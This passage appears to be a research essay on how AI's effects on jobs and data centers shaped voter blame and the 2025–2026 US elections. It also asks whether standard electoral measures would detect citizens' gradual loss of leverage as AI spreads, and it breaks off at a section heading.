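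*Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reports an even lower figure from more recent data by the polling company Gallup, with only 1 percent of laid-off workers naming AI or automation as the main reason. The two results are compatible, because AI can contribute to a layoff without being the main reason for it.

Laid-off workers may not know the real reason they lost their jobs, however. Restructuring was a common explanation in the Gallup data, and a company may restructure because AI lets it manage with fewer people. Surveys of laid-off workers also exclude anyone who never got a first job. Antoniades and colleagues cite evidence that AI has made some firms more reluctant to fill entry-level positions, although as of late 2025 they knew of no systematic evidence of widespread job losses.

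Many more people fear AI's effects than say they have suffered them. In 2026, 79 percent of Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Konduparty reports, 53 percent worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. If voters punish governments over AI and jobs in the near future, most will be reacting to what they expect or to what they think is happening to other people. Budi's comparison of economic judgments suggests that views of the national economy can affect how people vote, but that expectations matter less than past performance.

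### Calls for government action

People can want the government to deal with a problem that they don't blame it for causing. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Among those who had not read any political message about AI, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition about it. Many gave job losses as a reason for intervention.

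The other participants read a statement by a fictional politician. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced version combined the two. The table shows how each version changed participants' answers, compared with reading no statement.

| Message | Wanted politicians to intervene (percentage points) | Willing to sign a petition (percentage points) |
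|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to act, which would help to explain why parties have avoided it. But only the optimistic and balanced messages had this effect. Politicians' warnings about job losses persuaded more people that the government should intervene, and did not significantly reduce their willingness to sign. The warnings did not mobilize people either, though, which is a good enough reason for a party to campaign on something else.

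A petition is also a weak substitute for a vote. Only about 3 percent of participants signed one on the website, and the messages no longer affected policy preferences two months later.

Information about AI's benefits and drawbacks may change how people judge companies more than it changes what they want from governments. Magistro and colleagues ran experiments with about 8,000 people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Participants thought a firm's decision to automate was much fairer if it cut prices by 20 to 50 percent. But learning about benefits as well as drawbacks did not change which government policies they supported, and retraining was the most popular policy regardless of what they had read.

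### What has changed since 2024

Battiston and colleagues finished their main survey on November 4, 2024, the day before Donald Trump's election. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities has since risen, from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac polls cited in TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*.

Blue Rose Research (2026), a US polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people in March 2026. AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in importance, but Gizmodo reports that it had risen more than any other issue over the past year. Nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. This concern is closer to electoral blame than a general fear of AI would be, because it is about something the government has failed to do.

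Many people hold companies responsible too. torre.news' *Americans concerned over AI amid cost-of-living crisis* describes what appears to be the same poll. More than half of respondents said technology companies should be financially responsible for the jobs AI eliminates, and 58 percent wanted the government to put displaced workers first even if this limited the companies' profits. These voters blame the companies but expect the government to make them pay, so they could still punish a government that doesn't.

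Politicians have also begun to take positions on AI's effects on jobs. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. By June 2026 the responses under discussion in Washington included government stakes in AI firms (Garekar, 2026, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*).

The experiment might therefore turn out differently today. The drop in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear opinion yet about AI's effects on jobs, and there may now be fewer of them.

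### What parties offer

Voters can use an election to change AI policy only if parties take different positions on it. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) looked for such differences in about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find and classify speeches about AI and work, and checked its results against human coding. The model agreed with the main human coder on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 98 percent of 538 cases.

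Politicians still seldom discuss the subject. Speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2 percent of the total in 2023 to about 0.6 percent in early 2026. When speakers proposed a response, they mostly wanted to speed up AI adoption:

| Response | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Investment in AI and support for adopting it | 55.2 percent |
| Regulation or restriction | 21.8 percent |
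| Training | 20.6 percent |
| Compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income | 2.3 percent |

Parties differed most over whether AI is good for workers. Radical-left parties described it as a threat to work in about nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear view. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of theirs. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. Most radical-right speeches favored adopting AI, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely to support those parties. In most countries, voters who want tighter limits on AI at work therefore have to look to the radical left or, less reliably, the greens.

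Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, even after controlling for country, year and type of party. Governing parties have a reason to do this, since voters may hold them responsible if AI causes harm. Opposition parties have more to gain by pointing out the harm, which could help voters connect job losses with the government. But Chueri and Törnberg did not test whether a party changes its position when it enters or leaves government.

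### Officials who follow an algorithm's advice

Governments also use algorithms in their own decisions, including sentencing, policing and immigration. Some legal scholars worry that officials will follow an algorithm's advice so that they can blame the algorithm if something goes wrong. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the public would accept this excuse.

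Their first experiment used two samples totaling about 2,800 Americans. Participants read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian while drunk. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

Participants blamed the judge about 9 percent more when the judge had followed the algorithm's advice than when the judge had decided alone, and about 6 percent more when the judge had rejected the advice. These differences were small, did not appear in a second experiment, and did not affect whether participants would vote for the judge. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but did not blame the judge any less as a result. In Duch and Stevenson's account of coalitions, by contrast, voters divide a fixed amount of blame among the parties.

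Officials may still expect an algorithm to protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's finding that, in borderline bail cases in Kentucky, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely. Albright suggests that judges expected to receive less of the blame because of the recommendation. The experiments suggest they were wrong, but the belief could still affect their decisions.

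The experiments suggest that voters can hold officials accountable when an official makes the final decision. They are weaker evidence about jobs, because no official decides whether a private insurer hires clerks. Voters would have to blame the government for failing to prevent or soften the harm, which is harder to judge than a single decision in court.

### Public opinion in the fall of 2026

In the fall of 2026, most Americans disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults in late September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 31 percent approved. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 67 percent disapproved, and that about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to protect workers.

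International Business Times' *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI* (2026) reports an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. More than six in ten respondents saw a high risk that AI would make many jobs useless. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 57 percent said in September that Trump had handled AI poorly, up seven points since March, and 23 percent said he had handled it well. The UMass disapproval figure may be lower partly because about a fifth of respondents chose neither answer.

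These ratings show that people connect AI with the president, but not that they blame him for lost jobs. Some may dislike his opposition to slowing AI development, and others may disapprove of everything he does. A panel survey could test whether people who come to think AI is eliminating jobs then turn against the president's party.

Disapproval of the president had not given the opposition a clear advantage on AI either. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, a difference within the poll's margin of error, while 39 percent trusted neither. In a two-party system, some of those who trusted neither may still vote against the incumbent, but if the opposition won, it would have little reason to think that its AI policy had attracted them.

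Some voters may lose faith in politics altogether. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, Denmark, India and the United States, with support from Google DeepMind, an AI developer. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political system was "rigged", especially if they valued their work for more than the pay. The survey cannot show which belief came first. People who blame the whole system may see little point in replacing one government with another.

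Voters may also come to judge the economy differently. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to grow the economy but not create jobs. If they are right, a government could oversee rapid growth and still lose votes because people cannot find work. A researcher who measured economic voting only by growth might then conclude that voters had stopped caring about the economy.

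In the November 2026 midterms, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), but most were concerned about the price of gas and groceries. Worries about AI and work may have contributed to their answer, but the question could not separate them from other economic complaints. Data centers were a more visible local target for voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities did not want them in their communities.

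## Data centers and defeated incumbents in the 2025 and 2026 US elections

Americans who blame AI for their electric bills can more easily name an official responsible than those who fear losing work to it. Data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems, use so much power that utilities have to build new plants and lines for them, and public officials decide who pays. Voters removed some of these officials in 2025 and 2026.

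### Georgia's utility commission

Georgia's Public Service Commission regulates Georgia Power, the state's largest electric company. The commission's five members decide which power plants the company may build and how much of the cost it may charge to households, factories and data centers. Most states appoint their utility regulators, but Georgians elect theirs in statewide votes.

A lawsuit over that voting method had delayed the commission's elections since 2022. By the time two Republican commissioners, Tim Echols and Fitz Johnson, faced voters in November 2025, Georgia Power had raised its rates six times in about three years. Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard defeated them, each by about 25 percentage points. All five commissioners had been Republicans, and no Democrat had won a statewide election for a state office in Georgia since 2006.

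The commissioners may have foreseen the electoral risk when they froze the company's base rates in July 2025 until the end of 2028. The freeze left out some costs, such as storm repairs, and if it was meant to satisfy voters, it was too limited or came too late.

Data centers were only part of the complaint. Much of the increase in bills paid for fuel and for two nuclear reactors that cost more than twice the original estimate. The size of the defeat is hard to interpret because turnout was low, with no governor, senator or president on the ballot, and because Atlanta, a Democratic city, was electing its mayor on the same day.

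The defeat did not stop the policy either. In December 2025, before the winners took office, the commission voted unanimously to let Georgia Power add about 10,000 megawatts of capacity, mostly to serve data centers. Customers may be paying for the new plants for decades. The two Democrats joined the commission in January 2026, but Republicans still held three of the five seats.

### Governors and senators in 2026

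In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They also took at least five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Georgia, Iowa, Nevada and Ohio, according to *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026). These count as turnover at the state level, but not all were defeats of a sitting governor. Texas voters defeated Greg Abbott, who had been governor since 2015. Term limits barred the governors of Ohio and Georgia from running, so voters there could only remove the governor's party.

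All three winners had campaigned against data centers. Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new approvals in Texas until the legislature could pass restrictions. Keisha Lance Bottoms ran on a temporary statewide ban in Georgia, as Heatmap News' *If This Was a Data Center Election, Data Centers Lost* (2026) reports. Amy Acton promised curbs in Ohio.

In Ohio's Senate race, Republican Jon Husted, whom the governor had appointed to the seat in 2025, lost to Sherrod Brown by about five points. Brown's ads called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio," according to Lundry (2026) in *Data Center Doldrums*. In August, a memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck. Husted tried to limit the damage by sponsoring a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers need, but the bill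 failed.

In South Carolina, Republican Senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, whose ads called her "Data Center Darline." Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Graham had received $4.5 million in AI money, one of the largest sums for any candidate.

### Money and advertising

Estimates of spending on data center ads vary widely. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) published its estimate three days before the election. *AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections* (Associated Press, 2026) uses data from the tracking firm AdImpact and puts spending on television ads that mentioned data centers at more than $380 million. Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, which implies Democratic spending of at least $285 million. Newsweek gives $140 million for Democratic campaigns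 and their allies. An ad about grocery prices that mentions a data center once may count in one total and not in another.

Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives. Such groups struggled to turn their spending into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

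Yet the attack ads may not have worked well either. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. This could be because campaigns buy the most attack ads in the races they find hardest to win. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats found it hard to stand out.

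Elliott (2026), in *The GOP's Data Center Panic*, describes Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida changing position on data centers during the summer as polls turned, less than a year after state leaders of both parties competed to attract them with incentives. President Trump was the main exception, and said in August that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor."

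If politicians change their policies because they fear the voters, the threat of defeat has worked before anyone votes, but researchers will find less evidence of it in the election results. If both candidates in a race promise the same restrictions on data centers, the issue cannot decide the race, however much voters care about it.

### Newsweek's tally of defeated incumbents

Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, from 1 for a skeptic to 5 for a "booster." The day after the election, it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters, and concluded that the members most in favor of accelerating AI were the most likely to lose.

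The conclusion does not follow, because Newsweek did not report how many House Republicans overall were boosters. The table shows why this matters by treating the 15 losers as if they had been picked at random, without regard to their views on AI.

| Boosters as a share of all House Republicans | Boosters expected among 15 losers | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 7.5 | 0.4 percent |
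| 70 percent | 10.5 | 13 percent |
| 87 percent | 13 | 69 percent |

A count of 13 out of 15 would be remarkable if half of House Republicans were boosters, but would be expected by chance if nearly nine in ten were. Newsweek reported that Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on the part of the scale that covers data centers, compared with 1.97 for Democrats. The number of boosters cannot be worked out from an average, so it is unclear which row of the table applies.

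Many of the losers were also at risk regardless of their views on AI. Five of the 13 (Gabe Evans, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, Rob Bresnahan, Ryan Mackenzie and Scott Perry) had won in 2024 by less than two points. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except 1998 and 2002, and an ordinary swing could have unseated all five. Trump was unpopular, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. A fair test would compare boosters with other Republicans who held similar districts.

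Fifteen defeats is not unusual for the president's party. Voters removed 22 House Republicans in 2006, 52 House Democrats in 2010 and 30 House Republicans in 2018. But Newsweek counted while some results were still coming in, so the final number for 2026 is probably higher. Several states had also redrawn their districts since 2024, and a count of defeats leaves out members who retired because they expected to lose.

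Newsweek's Senate figure is unusable. The magazine counts two data center boosters among five defeated senators but reports the share as 60 percent instead of 40 percent. One of the two, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open Senate seat.

### What voters told pollsters

In the NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice of candidate for Congress. But voters said the same of many issues, including government corruption (90 percent), the cost of living (89 percent) and the war in Iran (74 percent). In an NBC poll before the election, only 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue.

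Lundry describes an experiment that helps explain the difference. In a survey that OpenAI paid for, the polling firm TrueDot.ai randomly split its sample in two. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced them. OpenAI's interest in a low number cannot explain the 24-point gap, because both halves were random samples from the same survey.

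Opposition to data centers crosses party lines, which limits how many votes it can change. Lundry reports that 62 percent of Republicans in the CBS News exit poll opposed having a data center in their community, but CBS News notes that most Republicans still voted for Republican candidates.

Democrats may still have gained an advantage on data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that they led by 21 points on the issue among voters in battleground areas, according to a poll from Climate Power, an advocacy group. On AI in general, neither party had a clear lead in September. Voters can prefer one party's position on data centers without changing their vote, and Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that the issue probably flipped few votes.

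### Counties with data centers

Election results, unlike polls, don't depend on how a question is worded. Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI safety, compared 1,540 counties in 16 states. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports that counties with large data centers moved 2.2 percentage points further toward the Democrats than other counties in the same states. The pattern appeared in 25 of the 27 governor and Senate races the group examined.

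Counties with data centers differ from other counties in many ways, so the group also compared only counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points in 2024. *Voters Reject Data Centers At The Ballot Box* (Scott, 2026) reports a 2.1-point gap among these counties, which shrank to 0.75 points after the group controlled for past voting, population, race and other factors. Other differences between the counties therefore accounted for nearly two-thirds of the gap.

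In strongly Republican counties where companies had only proposed a data center, the gap after controls was 1.1 points. The difference between 0.75 and 1.1 is small enough to be chance. If it is real, voters may react more to a project they can still stop, or the jobs and tax revenue from a finished one may win some voters over.

The gap was largest, at 2.2 points after controls, in nine strongly Republican counties where Humans First had held rallies against data centers. The same counties had no such gap between 2020 and 2024. But the group had good reason to hold its rallies in places where people were already angry.

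Republican vote totals fell more in strongly Republican counties with data centers, while Democratic totals did not change significantly. This suggests that some Republicans stayed home, though county totals cannot show what individual voters did.

Effects of this size would decide only close races. Even if every county in Ohio had a large data center and data centers caused the whole 2.2-point gap, Husted would still have lost by more than two points without them. Comparing counties could miss a statewide effect, however, just as it could miss a national reaction to inflation in 2024. Higher electric bills and Brown's ads reached Ohioans who live far from any data center.

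### Why voters could find someone to hold responsible

Several decisions about data centers belong to officials whom voters can identify:

| Decision | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a company can build on a site | City, county or township government |
| Whether it pays sales or property tax | State legislature and governor, sometimes local government |
| How much it pays for electricity | State utility commission |

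At least 38 states offer tax incentives designed for data centers, according to Scott. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the projected cost of the sales tax exemption in Texas is approaching $3.3 billion.

Decisions about electricity rates can determine whether a data center raises its neighbors' bills at all. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so the average price is $100. A data center then buys another 2 million megawatt-hours, and supplying it costs $400 million. If all customers share the costs equally, the price becomes

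$1.4 billion ÷ 12 million = $117 per megawatt-hour

If the commission makes the data center pay the full $400 million, everyone else still pays $100. If supplying the data center had cost only $150 million, equal sharing would have lowered the price to $96.

Voters can see their bills but not this calculation. A University of Houston poll that Lundry cites found that 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill. Scott notes that nobody has established that data centers raised household bills in the counties Humans First studied. Voters may therefore have punished some officials for increases that came from fuel prices or storm damage.

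Local voters could sometimes decide on data centers directly. In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote, and in November about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the rezoning, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by then. Lundry counted 47 local measures about data centers on November ballots, and the side that favored restrictions won 46.

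Support for restrictions was strongest in votes on specific projects, where it averaged 79 percent, compared with 51 percent in votes on procedures that did not mention data centers. Stockton University found a similar pattern in New Jersey, where voters split evenly on data centers nationally but 65 percent opposed one in their own town.

These referendums let voters control a site directly, without having to remove an officeholder. They have no comparable way to reject a rise in grocery prices or an insurer's decision to stop hiring clerks.

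### What the winners can and cannot change

By early December 2026 most of the winners had not taken office, so their policies were still promises. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes a debate over what the new majorities in Congress might do. Trump can veto a federal bill, and Democrats would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. States and cities can act sooner, and within days of the election more cities moved to ban data centers.

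The largest test will be in Texas. Heatmap News cites an estimate that Hinojosa's pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned data centers, depending on how she carries it out. Shares in AI and data center companies fell sharply after she won, which suggests that investors thought the new officials could seriously harm the industry's plans.

Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to win election as Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his victory, but his office has little say over whether companies build them.

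A state's control over electricity bills also depends on its grid. Most of Texas is on its own grid, so a pause on new data centers there could directly reduce the demand that Texans pay to meet. Ohio shares a grid and a power market with a dozen other states, including Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Even if Acton stopped every new project in Ohio, demand from Virginia could still raise Ohioans' bills. Federal regulators have told regional grid operators to address the risk that large users will shift their costs onto households, but no governor controls the outcome.

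Barrett (2026), in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*, points out that governors will find it harder to lower other prices, such as those of gas and groceries. A state also cannot protect its office workers from AI by refusing a data center, because their employers can use systems that run elsewhere.

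## Whether these measures would register a loss of leverage

Voters who turned against data centers in 2026 were mostly reacting to decisions that officials had made or could still make. Kulveit and colleagues worry about decisions that officials gradually lose control over. In their account, citizens lose influence as governments and firms hand more work and judgment to AI systems. Parties still campaign and governments still change, but election results have less effect on how people live. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar future, in which elections continue but power moves to the AI systems that generate officials' recommendations.

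Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, gave a more concrete version in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. In her scenario, Americans still vote, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, increasingly with AI systems that big technology companies run. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the most generous state benefits wins. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

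The standard measures could look healthy in Hadshar's scenario. Economic voting would be strong, because people would vote on their material benefits, and a party that let those benefits decline would lose office. Voters would have real leverage over benefits but almost none over other decisions, which neither measure covers.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. That is close to a definition of leverage, but researchers would still need a way to calculate it.

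### What existing dashboards track

Two projects track AI's effects on society, but neither appears to measure leverage. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website about gradual disempowerment, gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. Its description includes no electoral measure.

Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, in *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, built a pilot index of how vulnerable 27 countries are to AI that pushes them toward authoritarianism. Denmark scores best, at 86.2, and China worst, at 28.6. The index's five parts cover economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, state capacity and polarization, but not how much an election changes. Of its 117 indicators, 88 describe the general health of democracy rather than AI, so a country with sound institutions will probably score well even if its government controls little. Snell and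 colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could harm democracy without anyone intending it, and that their framework deals with deliberate misuse.

Democracy dashboards cover elections, but mainly whether they are free and fair. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes 153 forecasting questions about the United States. On one, forecasters gave a 3.5 percent chance that a party would keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026. International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) covers 29 aspects of democratic performance and provides for a report on every national election.

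Freedom House (2026) comes closer to measuring leverage. Its analysts give each country up to four points on each of ten questions about political rights. Three concern the conduct of elections, and another is whether the opposition has a realistic opportunity to gain power. Question C1 is whether freely elected leaders determine the government's policies. Under the guidance for C1, analysts should look for interference by unelected officials, armed forces, criminal gangs and foreign governments.

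A country could get full marks on all of these and still resemble the factory town, because a firm that lays off half its staff has not interfered with any policy. Freedom House does not usually treat a treaty as improper influence if a freely elected government ratified it, even when the treaty limits what later governments can do. By the same reasoning, a government that freely signed a long contract with an AI company would probably keep its points. Analysts also tend to change a score only after a specific event during the year and record gradual changes only occasionally, which makes a gradual loss of leverage hard to detect from the scores.

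The closest existing measure is the Bertelsmann Transformation Index's score for elected leaders' effective power to govern. On the scale given in Our World in Data's *Effective Power to Govern Score* (2026), a country scores 10 if no person or group can in practice veto what elected leaders decide, and 7 if some groups can keep control of certain areas or force through policies that suit them. A country might lose points if its government dropped a tax on AI because firms threatened to leave. But a country whose government could pass any law it liked would still score 10, even if none of those laws had much effect on employment. The index also covers only developing countries and countries in transition, which leaves out the United States and most of Western Europe.

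### The argument and its premises

The case for thinking that the standard measures could miss a loss of leverage has four premises:

1. Defeat rates and economic-vote coefficients depend on how votes respond to outcomes, whoever produced those outcomes.
2. Voters have leverage over an outcome only if the government can affect it.
3. AI systems and global firms may reduce governments' control over jobs, wages and prices.
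4. Voters may keep judging governments by those outcomes as if nothing had changed.

If all four hold, leverage can fall while the measures stay steady.

On the selection account, the coefficient b should fall when governments lose control, so a defender of b could reply to the first premise that b does contain information about control. This is a fair point, but b would then measure what voters believe about control, which is useful only if they are right.

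By definition, voters have leverage over an outcome through elections only if the government has some control over it. This applies to each outcome separately, so a government with no influence over wages can still decide on abortion law, policing and pensions, and voters keep their leverage over those decisions.

Citizens might also do well without leverage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI systems that reliably served people's interests. Similarly, the factory town would have few complaints if its owners were generous, but it would have no remedy if that changed.

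Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can delegate a great deal without being disempowered, since they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Leverage therefore depends on whether voters who disliked the results could get them changed, and a count of how many decisions AI makes is a poor measure of it.

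### Whether governments can still control AI's effects

The claim that AI will reduce governments' control is the most disputed of the four. An insurer decides how many clerks to replace, but a government can change the laws that insurers operate under. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects governments to be able to regulate AI companies, partly because there are few big ones and few leading states. It adds that if AI systems ever earned their own wages, people could easily tax that income at more than 50 percent. A government could also require employers to get a license before using AI for certain kinds of work.

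If such policies work, a government that does nothing has in effect chosen the job losses, so voters who punish it are punishing those responsible. The candidates for governor who ran against data centers in 2026 promised to use such powers.

This objection is strong in the United States, where the president and Congress have authority over most of the leading AI companies. It is weaker in Denmark. Danish voters can remove their government, which can tax or ban a foreign AI service within Denmark, but they have no vote on the government that regulates the company itself. If Denmark bans a service, Danish firms may lose business to foreign competitors that use it. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss taxing and regulating AI and see limits to both.

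A tax on AI might even weaken one source of citizens' influence. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, compares a state that lives on AI revenue to one that lives on oil. It argues that governments that no longer need their citizens' work or taxes lose the incentive to look after them, and gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. But Saudi Arabia and Oman are monarchies, whose rulers never depended on voters. An elected government needs votes even if it does not need taxes. Venezuelans voted out the governing party in four consecutive presidential elections from 1968 to 1983, while the country lived largely on oil. The danger is greater where a government that no longer needs taxpayers can also rig or cancel elections.

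*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that power would pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials rather than disappear. Its guess is that a future in which all humans lose power, even though AI does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what people intend. The difference between everyone losing power and a few people gaining it matters a great deal for humanity's future but less for this argument, because an ordinary voter who has lost influence over wages is not much better off if a billionaire has gained it.

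AI could also reduce elected leaders' control over their own administration. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) warns that AI can concentrate authority in the companies that provide the models and make institutions respond less faithfully to the public. In an early example, Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister, according to the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*. The government had built Diella with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models, and had first used it as a chatbot for online public services. Albanians can still vote out the politicians who appointed Diella, so the appointment alone did not reduce voters' leverage. Voters would lose some leverage if a new government could not run the service without the same foreign companies.

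But AI may instead give governments more control. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models governments that adopt AI to cut administrative costs and set up review procedures to constrain it. After an election, the new government inherits those procedures and can learn from them which actions will pass and which will attract scrutiny. Elections might then change the state's behavior more than they do now, including in ways the procedures were meant to prevent.

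Leverage could also grow because voters become better judges of policy. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models people as learning about policy partly through their jobs. A customs specialist at a port can judge a new inspection rule, but someone who coordinates customs, berths and trains is better placed to judge a plan to expand the whole port. When voters understand policy better, both candidates in an election have more reason to design good policies. If AI takes over narrow specialist tasks, more people will work in coordinating jobs and learn how the parts fit together, but fewer will if it takes over coordination. In the model, firms may choose to automate coordination for a small gain in productivity even when automating specialist work would be better for society.

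Bonomi found some support for the link between work and knowledge in Dutch and euro-area surveys, but the surveys do not test whether such knowledge improves government. If the model is right, the standard measures would miss this change too, because when two rival candidates improve their policies equally, neither becomes more likely to win. The defeat rate stays the same while citizens get better government.

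AI could therefore either strengthen or weaken governments' control, and the answer may differ between countries and between outcomes.

### Whether voters would notice

Research on commodity booms gives some reason to expect that voters would keep judging governments by outcomes those governments no longer controlled. But *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) also describes research in which an "attentive electorate" works out who was responsible.

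Voters might make more allowance for AI than Latin Americans made for copper prices and other world market conditions, because people hear about AI constantly and can name the companies that make it. But few people who have lost a job blame AI, and voters can't allow for its effects if they haven't noticed them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a more optimistic objection, that a gradual loss leaves time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. The same problem affects this objection, because a government or an electorate will respond only if something alerts it. If researchers rely on measures that stay steady while voters lose leverage, they may report for years that voters have as much power as ever.

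### An illustration with numbers

Suppose that b is 0.6 and that a government's policies can move growth by two percentage points. The government can then move its own vote by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. If AI and global firms reduce its influence on growth to half a point, it can move its vote by only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points, but researchers will still estimate b at 0.6.

The defeat rate depends on luck as well. Suppose an incumbent expects 51 percent of a two-party vote, and that scandals, candidates and other influences move the result with a standard deviation of 2 points. Growth varies through luck with a standard deviation that is also 2 points. Then

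standard deviation of the vote = √(2² + (0.6 × 2)²) = 2.3 points

If results follow a bell curve, the incumbent has about a 33 percent chance of falling below 50 percent. Now let the economy become more volatile, so that the standard deviation of growth is 5 points:

standard deviation of the vote = √(2² + (0.6 × 5)²) = 3.6 points

The chance of defeat rises to about 39 percent. But for an incumbent that expects 49 percent of the vote, it falls from about 67 percent to 61, because a weak government has more to gain from a lucky boom. If half of all incumbents expect 51 percent and half expect 49, the defeat rate is 50 percent before and after.

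Even the rise from 33 to 39 percent would be hard to detect. Researchers would need about 1,100 elections in each period to have an 80 percent chance of finding it statistically significant. Marx and colleagues' worldwide data contain 2,488 elections since 1946.

Governments' incentives change far more than the defeat rate does. Suppose the incumbent that expects 51 percent gets slightly more if it governs well and slightly less if it governs badly. At first the gap between the two results is 1.2 points, and governing well raises its chance of re-election by about 19 percentage points. After control falls and luck increases, the gap is 0.3 points, and governing well raises its chance by about 3 percentage points.

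Economic voting would meanwhile appear stronger. Growth would account for 69 percent of the variation in this incumbent's vote instead of 26 percent, simply because growth varies more. The margin of error for b would also be 60 percent smaller for the same number of elections. Researchers could easily conclude that the economy had come to dominate elections and that governments had more reason than ever to manage it well.

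### Four situations

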